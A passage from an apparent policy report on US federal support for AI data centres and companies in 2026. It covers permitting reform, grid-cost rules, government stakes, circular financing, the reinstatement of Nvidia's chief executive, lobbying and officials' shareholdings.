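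BAAJA keeps the existing deadlines of one year for an environmental assessment and two years for an impact statement. It adds deadlines for what comes afterwards, so that agencies generally have to decide on the remaining permits within 90 or 120 days of the environmental document. National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* lists several other changes that could save developers time:

- Opponents generally have 150 days to bring the main kinds of environmental lawsuit.
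- If an agency has violated NEPA, a court will ordinarily send the decision back for correction and leave the permit in force while the agency fixes it.
- Companies can upgrade many power lines and gas pipelines within existing corridors without a NEPA review.
- Agencies have less freedom to interfere with a project once it has all its federal approvals, although the exceptions are broad.

Environmental groups think BAAJA favours the AI industry. *BAAJA Will Make It Easier and Faster to Build Data Centers*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), finds in its text many of the highest priorities of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group. For example, developers who destroy only a small area of wetland can use a general permit instead of applying for an individual one, and BAAJA raises the limit from half an acre to two acres, in line with the coalition's recommendations.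 NRDC also expects BAAJA to lead to more gas pipelines, which would help developers who plan to generate power on site.

A published industry request that appears in a statute is evidence of open cooperation, the second rung of the ladder. It doesn't establish capture, because labour unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups also backed the bill for their own reasons, and 46 House Democrats voted for it. The limits on interference with approved projects could protect a wind farm, as well as a data centre, from a hostile president. Opponents also had a tactical reason to stress data centres, and they planned to do so within hours of the bill's release, according to a leaked transcript cited in Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Heatmap argues that the bill does something for the industry but isn't an unqualified gift.

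BAAJA's timing limits what it can do for AI in the next year or two. Many of its permitting rules already apply, but agencies have until June 2027 to update their own NEPA procedures. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has until June 2028 to write a new rule for connecting power plants to the grid, and regional grid operators then have six more months to file their plans. A data centre due to open in 2027 will therefore get little from the grid-connection reform. But Aaron Weiss of the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, warned in Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026) that the administration now has a two-year window to push through permits for drilling, mining and data centres on public land.

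### Who pays for the grid

American data centres used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than 4 percent of the national total, and Chen cites a projection of 426 terawatt-hours by 2030. To meet that demand, utilities have to build substations, lines and power plants. If they spread the cost over all their customers, households help pay for AI, whether or not Congress has voted for a subsidy. Chen also notes that developers often overstate how much power they will need, and a utility that believes them may build equipment nobody uses.

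The industry first responded with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, described in JD Supra's *The DATA Act of 2026 and the Future of Data Center Development*. The seven technology companies that signed it promised to supply or buy the new power generation they need and to pay for all the grid upgrades that serve them.

BAAJA turns part of the pledge into law. A utility may not charge other customers for the extra cost of serving data centres that reach 20 megawatts. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), a legal analysis of the bill as the senators released it, explains that this cost covers everything the utility spends only because the data centre connected, including new power plants. The utility must obtain financial assurances or contributions before it builds, and it can still recover its costs if the data centre leaves early. States may go further and charge data centres more than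 factories, put them behind factories in the connection queue, or make them bring their own power.

These protections have gaps. The rule against passing on costs covers only sites that connect on or after 3 December 2026, although Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who co-wrote the bill, said that "current and future data centers" would have to pay, in a statement quoted in WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*. NRDC adds that customers remain exposed to indirect costs. If data centres push up the wholesale price of electricity or gas, everyone's bill rises, even if the developers have paid for all the wires they need.

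The financial assurances may also prove weak. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer point out in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a data centre's legal owner is often a shell company, created partly to shield the large company behind it. They recall the telecoms builders that went bankrupt after the dot-com crash. If AI developers fail in the same way, a utility could hold a claim against a company with no assets. A promise from the shell company would not protect households from this, so much depends on whether regulators require something stronger, such as a cash deposit, as a "reasonable" assurance.

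The sums are small for the companies paying them. The consultancy Grid Strategies estimates that data centres will contribute about $55 billion to transmission over the next decade, $35 billion more than under the previous policy, according to a statement by Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill. The extra $3.5 billion a year is about half a percent of what the four largest builders plan to spend in 2026. A developer who loses hundreds of millions of dollars from a year's delay might gladly pay a share of that for a quicker connection. Google and Microsoft backed an earlier House bill on data centres' electricity costs, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. But technology companies also wanted the same treatment as other large power users, which BAAJA allows states to deny them.

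### Where projects still stop

These federal measures do not remove local opposition to data centres. In Heatmap's polling, 71 percent of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier, and disputes have broken out in hundreds of towns. Texas, which had courted the industry, had its own pause in August 2026. The Legal 500 analysis concludes that whether a data centre gets built still depends first on community support, and then on state and local zoning and permits. BAAJA leaves most of those state and local powers in place, so a developer that gets through the federal stages faster may still face a hostile county board.

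In Boulder City, Nevada, a developer and a federal agency tried to avoid the need for local approval. Townsite Solar 2, a company owned by a Houston hedge fund, applied to build a data centre on a site near the city. It withdrew its application after a public backlash, according to KTNV's *Interior Department pauses BLM's plans for proposed Boulder City data center*, and the city's planning commission voted against data centres in May 2026. The company already had the right to build a solar plant on neighbouring federal land, so it asked the Bureau of Land Management to let it build the data centre there instead. The bureau agreed without a new environmental study, reasoning that a data centre was "essentially like" the solar plant it had studied in 2023.

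The city and environmental groups appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, which hears challenges to the bureau's decisions and is part of the same department that had tried to speed up the data centre. In early September 2026 the board halted construction while it considered the case. Common Dreams' *Federal Panel Halts What Would Be First Data Center on Public Lands* reports that the board expected the environmental groups to win, because the two projects were not "substantially the same". KUNC's *In Nevada, a data center planned on public land is temporarily halted* (2026) quotes the board's finding that the national interest in building quickly did not outweigh the benefits of an open review.

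BAAJA could make such victories rarer. NRDC, which counts more than 35 data centre proposals on public land, warns that judges will no longer be able to suspend construction when an agency skips its NEPA review. It cites the Nevada case as an example of such a suspension, though that order came from an appeals board, not a court. Judges can still grant temporary relief for violations of other federal laws. But even if an opponent wins under NEPA, the developer may now be able to build the data centre while the agency corrects its review.

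For Townsite, the shortcut saved no time. An environmental assessment has a one-year deadline, so the company might already have finished one and begun to build. Instead it has to wait for the appeal, and it may need the assessment anyway.

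## Government stakes, guarantees and the prospect of a rescue

Faster permits and lower tax bills make a data centre cheaper to build, but its owner and lenders still lose their money if it fails. Government can take on some of that risk by buying shares in a company, guaranteeing its debts, or letting investors believe it would step in during a crisis.

### The government as shareholder

In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion to the chipmaker Intel for roughly 10 percent of its shares. Days earlier, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Trump said he suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Biden administration had already awarded Intel the money, so the deal gave the company little new funding.

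The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes such deals, counts 41 companies in which the federal government has taken stakes during Trump's second term. Most of the deals are much smaller than Intel's. The Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which makes rare earth magnets. Lithium Americas gave the Energy Department the right to buy 5 percent of the company in return for more time to repay a loan. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give about $2 billion to IBM, the chipmaker GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computers, also in return for shares. In February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, had put the total at about $10 billion. The quantum deals bring it to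 about $12 billion, roughly what the four largest data centre builders plan to spend every six days.

These stakes do little to finance frontier AI, since Intel makes few of the chips that train frontier models. They matter more as a precedent for the government owning part of a company it regulates. The government sets chip tariffs, grants export licences and buys chips for the military, and these decisions now affect the value of its own shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares it to a referee with a stake in one of the teams. The financial temptation to favour the company is slight, because the $8.9 billion Intel stake is about a tenth of one percent of annual federal spending. The political temptation is probably stronger, because a president who has announced a stake in a company will not want it to fail.

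The Center for Strategic and International Studies also sees a benefit in the stakes, which could protect supplies of metals and components that the country needs. DeHaven also objects on grounds of authority, because Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue but has not approved the current programme of share purchases.

In June 2026 Trump confirmed a report that officials were considering federal stakes in leading AI companies, and said that "pieces could be given to the American public". CNBC reported that White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for over a year. Under this plan OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and a fund holding them would pay part of the profits to American households. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a 50 percent public stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and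 Sanders "aren't that far apart" on some of the economics.

A fund like this would give the public a share in the gains, which Chen found missing from federal aid to data centres. Its effect on the pace of AI would depend on the voting rights attached to the shares. If households received cheques but had no vote, a senator who wanted to delay a dangerous model would have to defend reducing those cheques. A 50 percent stake with full voting rights could instead let the government order the delay.

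Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, but worried about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. Semafor then reported that he was weighing a federal purchase. An ordinary purchase of a stake as large as the one in Intel looks impossible. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so at that day's closing price of $165 the company was worth about $4 trillion. A tenth of it would cost about $400 billion, and the money committed to Intel would buy about 0.2 percent.

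### Circular financing

The AI companies also own parts of each other. In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees its own customers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 such transactions made since 2023. They combined about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt with $1.4 trillion in promises of future revenue, according to the IMF's summary of its October report, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026).

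In a scaled-down version of a typical deal, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which promises in return to rent $47 billion of computing from it over several years. The deal would also involve about $22 billion of debt, half of it tied to the laboratory. The cloud company can show the rental contract to its lenders and shareholders as evidence of demand, which makes it easier to finance the next data centre.

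Both companies do well if the laboratory finds enough paying customers. Otherwise, the cloud company's shares in the laboratory lose value, any loans the cloud company made or guaranteed may go bad, and the laboratory doesn't pay the promised rent. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the losses happen together. The risk is also concentrated because a handful of recipients hold most of the financing and owe most of the promised revenue, as Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

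The IMF's figures do not describe a fraud or predict a crash. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* points out that the three sums measure different things and should not be added together, and that the $1.4 trillion is neither cash nor guaranteed profit. The investing companies were generally in sound financial condition. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and a chipmaker may know better than a bank whether an AI company has real demand, but it is harder for outsiders to tell. The European Central Bank warned in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

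Nvidia supports its customers with guarantees as well as investments. If a small cloud company wants to borrow for a data centre full of Nvidia chips, a lender will charge less when Nvidia promises to cover part of any loss. Nvidia's latest financial disclosures list $118 billion of maximum gross guarantee exposure, according to Daniel Horowitz, a conservative podcast host at Blaze Media who opposes any AI bailout. That is the most Nvidia would owe if every guarantee came due and it recovered nothing, so the likely cost is much lower. Even the maximum is less than two quarters of Nvidia's profit, which was $65.3 billion in the latest quarter. Nvidia's shareholders bear the risk of these private guarantees, but the public would share it if Nvidia itself got into trouble and the government decided that it could not be allowed to fail.

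Circular financing can make a rescue more likely without anyone planning it, because officials have more reason to prevent a laboratory's failure when it would hurt several of the largest listed companies at once. The IMF instead advises regulators to limit borrowing in AI now, partly by requiring banks to hold more capital against their AI exposures and by capping how concentrated those exposures can be. Vamvakidis and Wu also warn that governments with high debts have much less room than before to support their economies after a shock.

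### The fall in AI shares and credit

Official concern about AI debt grew quickly. According to *IMF*, a Swedish news report by Realtid, the IMF's then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said in October 2025 that equity financed most of the boom, so a fall in share prices need not spread through the financial system. In April 2026 the IMF still judged the effect of circular financing on financial stability "modest currently", but by October it ranked an AI-driven correction among the three main dangers to world markets. In a November speech quoted in Richter (2026), *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said he expected the seven largest AI firms to owe more than $800 billion by the end of the year. Their off-balance-sheet obligations, such as leases, long-term contracts and guarantees, could exceed $3 trillion at their maximum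 nominal value.

Nvidia's share price reached a record $239.24 in October and had fallen by almost half by Friday 20 November. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell for seven trading days in a row and entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10 percent from its recent peak. The week of 16 November was one of the worst since the 2008 financial crisis, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, an Associated Press report. Nvidia's shares fell partly because its chief executive had just left in a scandal, so the fall does not reflect doubts about AI alone.

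Credit markets were under strain too. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that the annual cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, an Nvidia-backed company that rents out AI computers, had reached 13.14 percent of the insured debt. Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded close to 18 percent. The price of insuring Oracle's debt hit a record, and the bank HSBC sold about $300 million of debt from a data centre project in New Mexico for roughly 85 cents on the dollar.

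The strain varied widely between firms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $9.1 billion more on capital expenditure in the third quarter than its operations brought in, but it still had $265 billion in cash and securities. Barr noted that the cost of capital had risen significantly for the weaker firms that depend most on outside funding.

A reversal of AI investment might damage the wider economy less than the market panic suggests. In one IMF scenario, it lowers global GDP by up to 0.4 percent by 2028. That would hurt, but governments would still have alternatives to a bailout.

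### How an expected rescue changes lending

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else is expected to bear the loss. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any company.

Suppose a bank lends $10 billion for one year to a data centre builder. The builder has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, in which case the bank would lose 60 percent of the loan. The bank's expected loss is therefore 6 percent, or $600 million. If the bank thinks the government would repay lenders in full after half of all defaults, its expected loss drops to 3 percent, or $300 million.

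- Without the rescue, the bank has to charge about 6.7 percent interest to break even, before its own costs of funding.
- With the rescue, it breaks even at about 3.2 percent, and the builder saves about $350 million in a year.
- Taxpayers take on the other $300 million of expected loss.

The bank can also lend to worse projects. If the chance of default doubles to 20 percent and the bank still expects a rescue half the time, its expected loss is 6 percent, the same as on the safer loan without a rescue. A lender who was comfortable with the safer loan will now make the riskier one. The prospect of a bailout could therefore accelerate construction, but only if credit was holding it back, which is more plausible for a company like CoreWeave than for Alphabet. It mainly changes the behaviour of lenders, because shareholders may still lose everything in a rescue, as General Motors' did in 2009.

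Housing finance offers a precedent. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies with federal charters, sold bonds to buy American mortgages. The bonds carried a statement that the government did not guarantee them, but investors still accepted interest rates close to the government's own because they expected a rescue. In September 2008 the government took over both companies and protected the bondholders.

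There is no comparable evidence for AI companies so far. The sellers of insurance on CoreWeave's debt would have charged almost nothing if they had felt sure of a rescue. The price was 13.14 percent a year, which implies a roughly one-in-five chance of default each year if lenders recover 40 percent in a default, and somewhat less after subtracting the sellers' reward for bearing risk. HSBC also had little reason to accept 85 cents on the dollar if it thought the government would soon cover the debt.

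Prices like these are still consistent with lenders seeing some chance of a rescue. A one in five chance of default with no rescue costs a lender about as much as a two in five chance with a rescue half the time. An economist could distinguish the two cases by checking whether borrowing costs fall for strategically important AI companies, relative to similar firms, when officials make a rescue look more likely. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The autumn's credit prices suggest that lenders to the weaker companies did not count on a rescue.

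### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

The most direct federal intervention of the autumn involved Nvidia's leadership and cost no public money. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, left his post as chief executive in November after acknowledging a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US officials suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence, but the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors the company did not intend to bring Huang back.

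Trump spent the week arguing in public for Huang's return. On Friday 20 November he said that Huang should "make a big apology and go back", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. Over the weekend Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang and work with the board. Vance first checked with Attorney General Todd Blanche, then told the directors that the government did not see Huang as a security risk, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in The New Republic's *Trump Sent Vance to Save Jensen Huang’s Butt*. On Monday 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang.

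Nvidia said in its announcement that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and on that basis was confident that Huang posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials. Trump said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

Accounts differ on how directly Trump was involved. Semafor reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that he phoned into the board meeting. Trump declined to confirm this but said he was "represented at the board", according to The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*. He also told CNBC that he had "made the deal" and that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do".

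The assurances are the most troubling part. Trump pushed for the reinstatement despite concerns in his own national security agencies, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026). The Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation of Megaspeed over possible export violations, and the Commerce Department restricted American trade with the company on the day Huang returned. This doesn't prove that Huang did anything wrong, but an assurance that the government has no evidence against someone means less when a related inquiry is still open.

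Nvidia's shares rose more than 31 percent that day and recovered about a third of their losses since October, while the S&P 500 gained 4.7 percent. Trump conceded that the previous week's losses had "probably" affected his thinking. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials also cited economic concerns as a reason for his push.

Trump also had a personal interest, since financial disclosures show that he held Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. For every $10 million of Nvidia stock that he still owned on 23 November, he would have gained about $3 million in a day. A White House spokesman said that outside financial institutions manage the president's investments independently, and denied that the effort to reinstate Huang was a conflict of interest. Independent management would mean that Trump did not pick the shares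 to profit from his own decisions. But he would still have gained from any shares he held, and he could have known from his disclosures that he owned the stock.

### The state as servant or master

One reading of these events is that the state served capital. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against monopolies, said the administration "needs the AI stocks to keep inflating long enough to take credit for it". Many investors had signed a petition for Huang's return, and investors made a great deal of money when the president secured it. On this view, the government treated a fall in one company's shares as a national emergency and set aside its own security agencies' doubts.

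The opposite reading is that the state commanded capital. Nvidia's board had refused Huang's offer to return, and it gave way after the president and vice president pressed it. Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production Act against the board, according to a Washington Post report that Horowitz cites. That 1950 law lets the president direct private companies in the name of national defence. The Intel deal looks similar, because Tan agreed to hand over a tenth of his company only days after Trump called for his resignation.

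The White House also had its own aims. Dnews' *WSJ*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says Trump and Vance saw Huang as a counterweight to companies with closed models, which outsiders can use but can't download and run themselves. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and favours open models. An official also said that having Huang at Nvidia gave the United States the most leverage over the development and export of advanced chips, and Trump worried that Huang might otherwise go to work for a Chinese company. Politico's sources also cited open models as a motive, according to Mediafax's *JD Vance ar fi jucat un rol important*, a Romanian report. They described a divided administration in which many officials had rushed to condemn Huang.

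Nvidia's directors and shareholders wanted different things, and so did the president and his security agencies, but each reading treats either the company or the government as a single actor. The president overruled the directors and pleased the shareholders, so he commanded one part of capital and served another. Intel is a better example of command, since it gave up shares for money it had already been promised. Nvidia gave the government nothing that the public knows of, apart from whatever influence Huang's gratitude may bring.

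Most of this happened openly or became public within hours, and it amounts at least to open cooperation. It also comes closer to capture than anything in the permitting rules. Personal holdings and a close friendship between Trump and Huang are possible channels of influence, and vouching for an executive despite security agencies' concerns may depart from the government's mandate to protect national security. But Trump's wish to stop a market crash or his preference for open models could also explain the decision, so capture remains unproven. Three House committees had scheduled an interview with Huang for the week after his return, and Senate Democrats promised to investigate the administration's role.

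The link between Huang's return and faster AI development is weaker than it first appears. Nvidia had just reported record revenue, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, was interim chief executive, so the company would presumably have kept shipping chips without him. His return may have lifted share prices and so made it easier for AI companies to raise money, but it did not remove the doubts about CoreWeave's debt or the New Mexico project.

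### Denials of a bailout

Officials first had to answer the bailout question in November 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance AI chips, then withdrew the word within hours. The next day David Sacks, the White House AI czar, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, the others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Ten days earlier, in its letter to the White House, OpenAI had asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Public guarantees for a company's suppliers also benefit the company, but asking for them is different from asking the state to cover the company's own debts.

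The denial was still literally true in early December 2026, as the government had not publicly taken over the debts of any frontier laboratory or repaid its lenders. Some critics who already speak of a bailout use the word more broadly, as Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer do when they apply it to the permitting act. The others are warning about what comes next, including Horowitz, who argues that every new commitment makes it harder "to let losses fall where they belong tomorrow".

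Sacks's promise has held up better than his reason for it, which was that the government could let an AI company fail because others would replace it. That was plausible for a laboratory with several close rivals, but Nvidia has none. A year later the White House would not even let Nvidia replace its chief executive. A lender who saw this has some reason to think that the government would act again if Nvidia, or a customer whose failure would endanger it, could not pay its debts.

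A rescue would be much harder to arrange than a phone call to a board. The Federal Reserve can lend in an emergency, but since 2010 the law has required such programmes to be open to a broad group of borrowers, so it can't design one to save a single company. The president can convert money that Congress has already approved into shares, as he did with Intel, but only up to the amount available. A large bailout would need a vote in Congress. The House rejected the bank rescue on the first attempt in September 2008, during a far worse panic. A request in 2027 would go to a Democratic-controlled Congress, whose members have already begun asking for documents on the government's stakes.

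## How companies and officials shape the rules

A rule on safety testing or incident reports, or a decision not to write one, affects every developer, while a faster permit or a government rescue helps one project or company. Companies try to influence decisions about rules with lobbyists and campaign money. They also have former colleagues in government, and many officials own shares in AI companies.

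### Lobbying and campaign money

In federal disclosure filings, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million, though it lobbies on much besides AI. The filings give one total for all subjects, so they don't show how much a company spent on AI rules. Access to officials can also be worth far more than it costs. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum met representatives of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet more than 20 times between January and November 2025, according to ProPublica.

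Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. These committees can spend without limit on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

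Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom had won when the article appeared, with two races still open. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

Those win rates, 85 and 59 percent, are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Sledge calculated from election records that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the largest of those bets. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee put $4.8 million behind Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who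 lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million for him, nearly twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Reports that blame industry money for his defeat omit this difference. Leading the Future also lost some donors over the race. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

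Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Politicians who side with the industry now risk losing votes, and campaign money may not make up for the loss.

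Donors who oppose new rules have an easier task than donors who want them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress. A regulation bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can block it, and even with every Democrat in favor it would need four Republicans. Trump would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override his veto. Campaign money might have its largest effect on bills that never reach a vote, where its influence is also hardest to detect.

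Some technology donors gave far more than either network spent. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election, and Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Those donors have many interests besides AI, so it is hard to say what they were paying for.

### Industry figures in government

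On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI named after his preferred term for the technology. Two of its four leaders come from the technology business. Scott Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which he helped build from its start in 2009. Emil Michael was Uber's chief business officer, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Both already held senior government posts.

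Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he was a Wall Street lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later chaired the investment firm Apollo Global Management. The fourth leader, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. He spent most of his career as a lawyer in government and private practice.

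Critics often cite David Sacks's appointment as AI czar. He has left that job but still advises the president. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also advised the president in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

As with Trump's earlier appointments from the industry, these careers alone don't show who influenced whom. That would take evidence of former industry figures arguing for something their colleagues would otherwise have rejected, and there is little sign of that in the force. The policy may not depend on the investors' presence, since Clayton, who has no background in technology, makes the same case for speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal.

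### Officials' shareholdings

In November 2026 ProPublica counted 380 of Trump's political appointees who owned Nvidia stock or had another financial tie to the company, themselves or through a spouse. More than 320 had ties to Alphabet and more than 240 to Meta. Some appointees are counted for more than one company.

The count shows that many people in the administration gain when AI companies do well. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so the 380 are a little under a tenth of the total, and probably a larger share of the senior officials who have to publish their finances. But the count gives equal weight to a veterans' affairs official with a few hundred dollars of Nvidia shares and a trade official with millions. It also needs a baseline, because Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world and many well-off Americans of any party own its stock. If a similar share of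 Biden's appointees held the stock, the count would be better evidence about appointees' wealth than about AI policy.

Burgum leads the department that offers federal land to data centres. Save Our Parks, a group that opposes his land policy, estimates that he has between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies through Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. The group based its estimate on the companies' own marketing. Many software firms advertise their use of AI, but a lease for a data centre in Nevada does little for most of them. Burgum's incentive to favour such leases could therefore be weaker than the total suggests.

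Steve Pearce has a more direct conflict of interest. He runs the Bureau of Land Management, which decides on applications to build data centres on public land. He has also invested in Titan Development, a property company that has managed several land purchases for data centres in the Southwest. Pearce promised to sell many of his AI holdings but not his stake in Titan.

Criminal law prohibits only serious conflicts of interest, such as an official approving a permit for a company in which he is heavily invested. Ethics experts told ProPublica that Burgum's investments appear acceptable under that law. Under other ethics rules, which carry no criminal penalty, officials are supposed to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Richard Painter, George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said he would insist that Burgum stay out of decisions that could create that appearance. The Interior Department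 replied that Burgum had met his obligations and that his investments did not drive his choices, and the bureau similarly defended Pearce.

House Democrats are investigating Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Nvidia holdings associated with his family. His department's agents spent months looking into whether Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company in the Huang affair, had smuggled chips. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case went to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. This case may get a clearer answer than most because Congress can obtain the emails and dates that would show whether the lawyers' call or the family's holdings made a difference.

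### The argument that rules would help China

Industry figures have argued since the mid-2010s that regulating American technology companies would let China overtake them. The AI Now Institute traced the argument through several policy fights, and Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, described its use in the fight over state AI laws.

| Rule at stake | Who used the argument | What happened |
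|---|---|---|
| Federal privacy law | Technology industry | The main bills of 2022 and 2024 failed |
| Antitrust package of 2022 | Technology industry | Died in Congress |
| AI accountability bill | Technology industry | Did not pass |
| Copyright limits on AI training | OpenAI, in 2025 | Left to the courts, where early rulings rested on ordinary copyright law |
| State AI laws | Supporters of a ten-year ban in Congress | The House passed the ban and the Senate removed it |

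Bills can fail for many reasons, so the first three results are weak evidence that the China argument worked. The 2022 privacy bill, for example, stalled partly because California's politicians didn't want a federal law to override their state's stronger one. The clearest test was a direct vote on whether to stop states from regulating AI, and the side making the China argument lost 99 to 1.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any safety gain from oversight. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House in March 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told officials that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of the global competition.

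Abiri argues that the belief rests on three assumptions and that all of them are false:

- **A lead lasts.** He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules for speed therefore gets an advantage that soon disappears.
- **Rules slow companies down a lot.** He cites companies that found good governance helpful, and research on environmental rules that encouraged innovation.
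- **Speed makes a country safer on balance.** He expects the opposite, because powerful models without safeguards also help hackers and people who want to build biological weapons.

The shrinking gap can support either side. If the lead is down to two percent, someone who worries about China could say that even a short delay would lose it. The right reading depends on whether a lead of a few months matters for security, so the first assumption relies on the third. His evidence on the second assumption is weaker, since much of it comes from other industries. If he is right about it, though, the critics' argument is weaker too, because removing rules that barely slow anyone would barely speed up AI development.

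Abiri thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. But officials may have reached it for their own security reasons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, promoted a similar view of technology and economic security, and his administration restricted chip exports despite protests from Nvidia and Oracle. A government that was only repeating the industry's talking points probably wouldn't have closed off a huge market to its leading chipmaker. Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to run AI policy is also consistent with a real concern about foreign rivals.

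Officials and investors may also have formed the view together. Jacob Helberg of Palantir co-founded the Hill & Valley Forum, which has brought technology executives and members of Congress together since 2023 to counter Chinese influence. Trump later nominated him to a senior State Department post.

Officials can sincerely fear China and still disagree about safety rules. Biden's officials shared the fear and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump's officials cancelled that requirement, but in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, they agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. But an administration that accepts the risk of selling these chips to China has a harder time arguing that requiring safety reports is too dangerous. Its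 concern about China can be genuine and still carry more weight when it supports what the industry wants.

Burgum has extended the argument to opponents of data centres. When a Fox News interviewer confronted him with a poll in which 70 percent of voters opposed data centres, he blamed much of the opposition on "foreign influence" and misinformation.

### The attempt to override state laws

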